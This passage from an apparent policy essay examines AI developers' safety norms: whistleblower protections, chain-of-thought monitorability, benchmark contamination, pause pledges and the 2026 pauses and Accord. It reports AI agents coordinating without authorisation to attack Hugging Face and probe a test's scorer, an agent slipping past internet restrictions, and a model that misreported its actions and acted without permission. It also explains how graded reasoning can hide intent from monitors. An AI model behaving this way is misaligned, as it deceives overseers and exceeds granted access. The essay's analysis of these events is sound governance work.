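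Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that April, refused to sign. According to the New York Times, he was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million. After the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers that contained similar provisions and bore Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the obligation was mutual.

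Other norms of secrecy in the industry can persist because people share them, but the silence of departing staff also relied on a contract that its signatories could not discuss. Outsiders could therefore easily have mistaken the lack of public criticism for a sign that those staff had few complaints.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. It asked companies to accept four principles, which California's later statute adopted only in part.

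| The letter's request | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements that bar criticism over risks, and no financial retaliation for it | A ban on contracts and policies that stop protected reports, but no general ban on non-disparagement terms |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous internal channel at large developers, with reports to directors every quarter, and access to a state hotline |
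| A culture that lets staff criticise the company publicly | No equivalent |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information on risks if other channels fail | No protection for disclosures to the press or public in the new provisions |

### Whom the whistleblower clauses protect

SB 53's new protections apply to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

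The second ground answers the letter's main complaint, because an employee does not have to show that anything illegal happened. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that the danger must meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The institute adds that outside evaluation companies get no protection from retaliation. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report violations.

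The procedure favours employees who sue. They only have to show that their report more likely than not contributed to the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. Courts can order a temporary halt to retaliation while a case continues and make a losing developer pay the employee's legal fees.

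New York adopted California's incident definition but not its whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster notes. The European Commission's Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of what might indicate a healthy risk culture. The AI Act itself offers stronger protection, since Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive also protects some public disclosures, such as those made after authorities have failed to act on a report.

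Most of SB 53 requires safety practices that the leading developers had already adopted. The statute's findings describe safety frameworks as an existing best practice, but they do not describe protecting critics that way. Its whistleblower protections instead replaced an expectation that staff would stay silent. More than a year earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit terms that restricted criticism, and Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The statute makes it harder for any developer to return to discouraging covered employees from speaking up.

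SB 53's new protections for staff who speak up are narrow. Suppose an OpenAI employee had learned of the Medicare breach in August 2026 and, frustrated by the delay, had written to Services Australia. The act's new provisions would not have protected that message, because they do not cover reports to foreign agencies. The employee could have gone to the Attorney General instead, but would still have needed reasonable cause to believe that the breach revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The act probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

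## Restraint in training methods and in pace

Some safety norms limit how developers train models or how fast they build new ones. Developers broadly agree on the main restraint in training but have put little of it into standing policy. They have made several written promises about pace since 2018, but the best known, Anthropic's pledge to pause, lasted less than two and a half years.

### Leaving the chain of thought alone

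Many models reason step by step in text before they answer. Developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning to cheat or cause harm. Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which automated graders score the model's attempts at a task and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The norm is to leave the chain of thought out of the score. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the text a poorer guide to what the model will do.

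OpenAI researchers published experiments on this problem in March 2025 and advised against such training. That July, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) turned the advice into a joint position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called the chance to monitor models this way new and fragile, and asked developers to consider how their development decisions would affect it. Eleven of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. Among them were OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The paper did not bind their employers, but it is good evidence of a shared expectation among senior people at rival companies.

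OpenAI included the norm in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a company statement published on 28 September 2026. The statement argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier RL run, ideally with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

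These were "initial guidelines" that OpenAI expected to revise, and it said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. OpenAI has a standing document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the risk processes in it apply to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, whereas grading happens earlier, during training.

OpenAI has also added monitorability results to the system cards of several models, going back to o3, and has released test data and code so that other developers can start reporting theirs. Anthropic's public record on the norm consists mainly of reports about particular models. The joint paper shows what some researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta expect, but it isn't company policy. None of the four companies appears to have written the rule into its safety framework, so any of them could probably start grading chains of thought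 without breaking a standing commitment.

### Accidental breaches

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken the norm without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) describes three cases at Anthropic:

- **Claude Opus 4:** graders could see the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this.
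- **Claude Opus 4.6:** a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training.
- **Claude Mythos Preview:** another error exposed it in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The Opus 4 case suggests that Anthropic did not yet treat the norm as a settled rule in early 2025. By 2026 it was reporting exposure as a mistake. Redwood guessed that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable check for future models. Redwood also noted that Anthropic relied little on chains of thought in its risk assessments, so protecting them was not a top priority.

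In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake in training several recent models. It found the problem only after building an automatic detector and scanning past training runs. Even specialists could not tell from outside which company was keeping to the norm.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Access to the reasoning had made no easily measured difference to graders' scores, and the models' monitorability results had stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on monitorability. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of attempts.

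OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published an independent assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and wrote that its evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about the affected models. He still worried that general measurements could miss a change in something rare but important, such as evidence of bad intentions. He put the chance that training had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3 per cent.

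The review also shows how much outsiders have to take on trust. OpenAI's draft lacked information the reviewer needed, and the company added most of it after he asked. But for commercial reasons it kept secret the scale of its RL training, which was central to estimating the effect. The reviewer wrote that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. Apollo Research may be able to see more. According to Mowshowitz, one of the claims it will test at OpenAI is that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

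These lapses are further evidence that the norm exists, because both companies disclosed them as errors and Redwood criticised Anthropic for poor processes although Anthropic had broken no written rule. The lapses also raise doubts about what a written rule should cover. Redwood's reviewer warned against focusing too much on grading, because other parts of training may do more to make chains of thought unreliable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable. A developer could therefore obey a ban on grading and still lose the monitorability that the ban was meant to protect. A duty to measure and report monitorability would serve that purpose more directly, though it depends on tests that OpenAI itself describes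 as imperfect.

Voluntary checks on training can also lapse quietly. Anthropic had a goal of reviewing a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, its public statement of how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company retired the goal in October 2026 and no longer runs the review routinely, because the review had found nothing that existing processes missed. Ending the routine review may have been a sensible use of staff time. But a regular check of what graders receive might have caught the earlier errors, though this review was not designed to find exposed chains of thought.

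### Keeping test questions out of training data

Developers have a related custom of trying to filter known test questions out of training data. If a benchmark's questions and answers contaminate that data, a model can score well from memory, and its score no longer shows what it can do.

To make this easier, researchers who write benchmarks often add a canary string to each file, a long random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete every document that contains it. Outsiders can also ask a finished model to complete the string. A model that succeeds was almost certainly trained on text containing the string, but that text may only have been an article about the benchmark. Success therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model was trained on the questions.

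OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large set of language tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data even though the benchmark's files carry a canary string. The company left BIG-bench out of its published results. Canary strings also don't work when someone copies the questions to another website without the string.

California's SB 53 does not mention contamination, so a developer's summary of its risk assessments need not reveal whether the model had seen the test questions in training. The omission matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that has learned the expected answers to a safety test may look safer than it is. A model that has memorised questions about biology will instead look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution.

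### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the industry's most far-reaching promise about pace in its Charter of April 2018. The company worried that the late stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

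Keeping the promise would require a large sacrifice from OpenAI, but OpenAI could easily avoid it because it decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close to AGI. The suggested trigger is a probability, on which experts disagree widely, and the Charter gives no outsider the authority to decide whether it has been met. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause. No developer had stood aside for another when OpenAI wrote the Charter, so the clause stated an intention rather than an existing practice.

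### What Anthropic is said to have promised

At Anthropic the difficulty is the reverse, because people remember an assurance that appears in no known public document. The company did publicly explain some of its early restraint, writing in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It offered Claude to the public only once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. It also wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. These statements described past decisions and a general aim, but did not commit the company to holding back later models.

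In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it beat GPT-4 on common benchmarks. Several people concerned with AI safety objected that they had understood Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and others recalled hearing this from Amodei. Defenders of the company said it had never made such a commitment and had only explained how it thought about releases at the time.

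Both sides may remember the same conversations accurately. A founder who says "we don't plan to push the frontier" may be describing current strategy, while an investor or future employee hears a promise. It was also unclear what counted as pushing the frontier. GPT-4 was a year old when Claude 3 appeared, so a supporter could say that Anthropic had caught up with the frontier, and a critic could point to the company's own claim to be ahead. The objections are good evidence that some people expected restraint, but they cannot show that Anthropic promised it.

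### The pause pledge and its removal

Anthropic's pledge to pause was much better documented. The company committed, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In its October 2023 list, the UK government recommended that developers be prepared to pause development or deployment if the safeguards they had specified were not in place.

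Many companies' conditions for pausing were loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent.

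Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic would now pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison for every revision of the policy from version 2.2 onward, which made the change easy to find. Zhu also found that most of the changes he traced across the industry weakened or removed a commitment.

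Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could meet some of the strongest security requirements without help from others. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

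Critics replied that the pledge existed precisely for times of competition. A company that is far ahead and has little to lose hardly needs a written rule to slow down. Chris Painter of METR, who welcomed other parts of the new policy, told Time that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that rivals have little reason to join a promise that lapses if they refuse.

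Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long pause. A company that stopped for two years while others continued would probably lose customers, staff and influence, and the world might be no safer. The argument is weaker for a delay of a few weeks to repair a specific safeguard, which would harm the company far less. The old pledge covered both, and Anthropic could have kept a firm commitment to short delays.

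### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and assess whether the adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

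Anthropic's policy already contained a similar exception before version 3.0. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic could lower its own requirements. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made this exception much broader.

The case for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. The objection is that each developer's decision changes the comparison for the next. Suppose one company releases a model with weak protection against misuse, and a second relaxes its own safeguards but stays slightly stricter than the first. A third can then cite two competitors instead of one to justify relaxing its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors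 could weaken standards collectively over time. OpenAI's conditions slow this process, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are met.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. Most of these decisions did not follow from a published rule that required a pause.

| Developer and time | What it held back | Reason | Did a written rule require it? |
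|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | Internal access to a model for long tasks | Failures that its existing tests had not covered | No published rule covered the failures |
| OpenAI, August | RL training of models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned RL run | The Hugging Face attack and signs of critical cyber abilities | Partly |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments, for several weeks | Improvements to security and alignment | Apparently not |
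| OpenAI, September | Tool-using work with its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions during training | Apparently not for a pause this broad |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and acting without permission | No specific threshold |
| Anthropic, reported in December | Pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) of new advanced models, for six weeks | Independent of any safety incident, according to the company | Apparently not |

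OpenAI could hardly have relied on a threshold in the July case, because nobody had designed a test for the problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that employees saw new kinds of failure during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. A policy that listed required tests in advance would have missed the problem, which supports leaving managers some discretion.

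The August pause came closest to following a written rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and also during development for models with "critical" capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. Many of OpenAI's research systems did not yet meet the stricter security standards it had set, so continuing work on those systems would have been hard to reconcile with the framework. But the framework did not require a two-week pause, and OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack.

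OpenAI used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments. It resumed work in stages, and a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also adopted a rule for individual alerts. Staff are expected to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm. The rule has a defined trigger and a time limit, which makes it much more precise than most pause clauses in safety frameworks. But it covers only the affected activity and doesn't settle when the company should stop training its most capable models altogether.

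That broader question arose in September, when an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A 30-minute rule might require stopping that agent's training run, but OpenAI paused far more, including tool-using work with its other most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's later proposals, says the company has since described the pause as harmful to its competitive position and as the sort of decision it has to make without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

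The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from that pause. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Neither problem falls under the categories for which the Preparedness Framework set formal capability levels: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

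Given that explanation, the case is weaker evidence of costly restraint, because any company might hold back a product that misleads its customers. The pauses in training are stronger evidence because they delayed research that customers would never have seen.

In November, OpenAI described a more regular process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, given the current state of safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, but the post doesn't commit it to doing so. The safety reviews are required, but the level of evidence a model needs to pass them is left largely to managers' judgement.

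The year's events count partly against Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, since both companies stopped important work for weeks without waiting for every rival to do the same. But these events do not show that either company would accept a pause of many months, or that managers will make the same choice next time, when a competitor may be closer or the evidence of danger less clear.

### Attempts to set a common pace

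A company that restrains itself alone can always worry that a rival will use the delay to get ahead. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which then had a clear lead, could reciprocate by releasing no larger models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. This exchange would have been informal and would not have bound either company.

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, since it could not coordinate alone. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was another attempt to make restraint a shared rule. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to create a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could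 turn such appeals into shared written standards.

By December both companies had made more concrete proposals. Amodei presented ideas for legislation on the pace of frontier development, and hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom reports. A developer whose models were about to pass a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The industry could raise the limits as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting the more cautious companies at a disadvantage.

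Under OpenAI's 2018 Charter, OpenAI would have stopped competing and helped a rival develop AGI safely. The new proposal keeps every company competing but makes them all stop at the same thresholds. It is closer to the original if-then idea, which did not include shared thresholds.

Agreeing on how to measure the limits is difficult. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

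For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. A developer that had graded its model's chain of thought might then struggle to meet them, even if no rule mentioned grading.

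## What leads developers to write a norm down

Developers seldom explain fully why they write a norm down, and several causes often act at once. OpenAI, for example, proposed shared limits on AI abilities in December 2026 after months of security incidents, government pressure and appeals from Anthropic, any of which could have prompted the proposal. Six causes recur: a public incident, a government request, a rival's example, criticism from staff and outsiders, a legal benefit, and the commercial advantage of rules a company already meets.

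### How norms spread

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how norms spread among states. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. If enough governments join, others follow quickly in a "cascade", largely because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink found that the cascade rarely began before about a third of states had adopted the norm. For example, about 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

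Capability thresholds spread in a similar way. ARC Evals campaigned for them, Anthropic adopted them in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised similar policies eight months later. The one-third figure means little in an industry with about half a dozen leading companies. But Finnemore and Sikkink also observed that some states are "critical" because a norm can't achieve its purpose without them. An AI safety agreement needs the companies with the most capable models, just as a landmine ban needs the countries that make landmines.

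Unlike AI developers, the states that gave up landmines were not competing for the same customers. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why many companies sign a text than for explaining how strict the text is.

### A public incident

An incident can show managers which precaution failed, and can damage companies that had no part in it. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) studies this in the American nuclear industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open. Much the same thing had happened to a valve at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of that year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and circulate reports of mishaps.

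As Rees's title suggests, the utilities believed that one more accident at the worst-run plant could ruin them all. INPO inspected plants with teams that included staff from other utilities. It graded each plant and revealed the grades to the industry's chief executives at private meetings, where a manager with a bad grade had to face his peers.

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and the company's top managers left. The 1979 accident led the utilities to write standards, but INPO had much more influence over a stubborn company when a regulator could close the plant.

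Unlike AI developers, most of those utilities also had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing what they knew about safety. Developers can also write a norm down without an incident, as Anthropic did when it wrote its first thresholds for catastrophes that had not happened. Rules written after an accident may focus on preventing the same accident and give less attention to other dangers.

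### A government request and the threat of law

A government can ask for a voluntary text much faster than it can pass a law. Companies have a reason to agree if they expect the alternative to be a law written by someone else. The White House commitments of 2023 followed this pattern, as did the safety policies that the British government requested before its summit that year. In both cases the request is on record, so the evidence that it prompted the text doesn't depend on timing.

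Unpredictable government action can also lead to norms being written down. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies called the government's actions excessive. Industry leaders complained that the government was acting ad hoc, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a standing regulator. Written rules would have helped the companies predict what the government might do next.

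Companies kept signing voluntary texts in the autumn of 2026, even though the White House showed little interest in binding rules. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI safety warnings were a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Threats of legislation from Congress and the states may explain why companies still signed. Signing can also weaken that threat, if legislators conclude that the companies have already dealt with the problem.

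### Imitating a rival

Once one company publishes a policy, its rivals can adapt it and critics can compare those rivals with it. Amodei made this point in June 2025, when he argued that Anthropic already disclosed how it tested its models and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A clearer case came in September 2026, when Sam Altman quickly said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators.

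Similar policies can also have a common cause. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework about three months after Anthropic's policy, but in the meantime the British government had asked leading companies for such documents. Companies may copy only a policy's form, as some did by publishing safety frameworks without capability thresholds. OpenAI also matched Amodei's proposal only in part, since its terms for evaluators were narrower. Rivals can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones, particularly when their policies let them relax safeguards in response to competitors.

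### Staff, scorers and the press

Employees can put pressure on a developer by resigning or speaking out, researchers by grading its policies, and journalists by asking why a promised document is missing. The evidence that such pressure works is strongest where a company changed course within days. OpenAI released former employees from most of its non-disparagement terms soon after Vox revealed them, and it is hard to find another event that week that would explain the decision. Staff may also have influenced Amodei's September essay. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) presents the essay as a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left with a grave warning about AI.

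Pressure of this kind often produces whatever text is easiest to write, since a company can add a paragraph to raise its score without changing what its engineers do. Companies that score well can also drop their promises. Anthropic came first among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025, and the following February it removed its pledge to pause. Critics can also respond to an incident only if they know about it, and OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year.

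### A legal benefit for following a text

Companies sometimes benefit from following a written text. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice, for example, get an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act, though this was not enough to persuade Meta to sign. American competition law gives companies a different reason to want official approval for joint rules. Fladgate reports that Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards.

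The law can also discourage a company from putting things in writing, as California's fines for breaking a framework may do. Incident reports carry a similar risk, because a candid report could become evidence against the company that filed it unless the law limits how the government can use it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Australia's plan for a frontier AI law did not mention such limits, although an Australian government review recommended exploring protections for those who report.

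### Rules that large firms already meet

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they govern rather than the public. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule requiring safety testers, lawyers and auditors would add little cost for an AI company that already employs them, while a smaller rival might have to hire a department.

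After Amodei requested a waiver, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Fladgate. He warned that people could see this combination as "moat digging", or building barriers against competitors.

The main difficulty for this argument is that the rules mostly exempt small companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that SB 53, which Anthropic backed in 2025, applies only to companies with highly capable models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's federal framework of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would fall below both thresholds,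 although a well-funded one with no revenue could exceed the second.

A large developer may also want a law for a reason that helps the public. Amodei argued in 2025 that companies might become less willing to disclose safety information as their models grew more powerful, and that legislation could keep them disclosing it. Such a law stops a company from gaining an advantage by dropping a practice its rivals continue.

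These replies address only the charge that large companies want to shut out small ones. Large companies could also benefit from rules that require little, replace stricter ones or make it hard for a government to intervene, and exempting start-ups would not prevent that.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the Accord

An unusual number of new texts appeared in the second half of 2026, and a major incident occurred near the start of that period. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents to 11–13 July. The agents were taking a test of their cyber abilities and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out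 how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body on 14 July, before the breach was public. The body would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokerage firms and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Bessent's plan was similar, and Claims Journal traces it to complaints about the government's conduct, not to the breach. The idea of a standards body did not come from the breach, though the breach may have made it seem more urgent.

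Company policies then began to change. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack. On 16 September OpenAI promised to report unexpected model behaviour more systematically and published six previously undisclosed cases. Axadle's *Britain's King Charles Warns of AI's "Existential Dangers"* reports that the new system covers unauthorised actions and attempts to escape oversight, and that it followed a series of incidents since July. OpenAI said that people outside the companies needed evidence they could examine. It had told Services Australia about the Medicare breach on 10 September, and the Australian prime minister made the breach public on 23 September.

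*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027 without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports describe no enforcement powers, and the account rests on unnamed sources.

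Without government backing, the body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. Most American brokerage firms must belong to FINRA by law, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. An AI company could leave a voluntary body. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from financial history that such organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom supports that conclusion.

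On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary text known here as the Accord. Fladgate says that OpenAI's decision to cancel a model over safety concerns prompted Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to call the meeting with the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that each company promised:

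1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
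4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

Public companies already use a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee. The Accord has no common auditor or test method, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's text, which allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

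The same text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Korea Times reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for much the same thing twelve days earlier when he criticised calls for a slowdown. The Accord therefore includes written controls and audits but not the shared pace that Amodei wanted.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the Paris call

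Reports of Anthropic's draft federal bill appeared on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would require developers to test their models, publish findings and submit to periodic review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

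Under the draft bill Anthropic has pitched, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models* adds that the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

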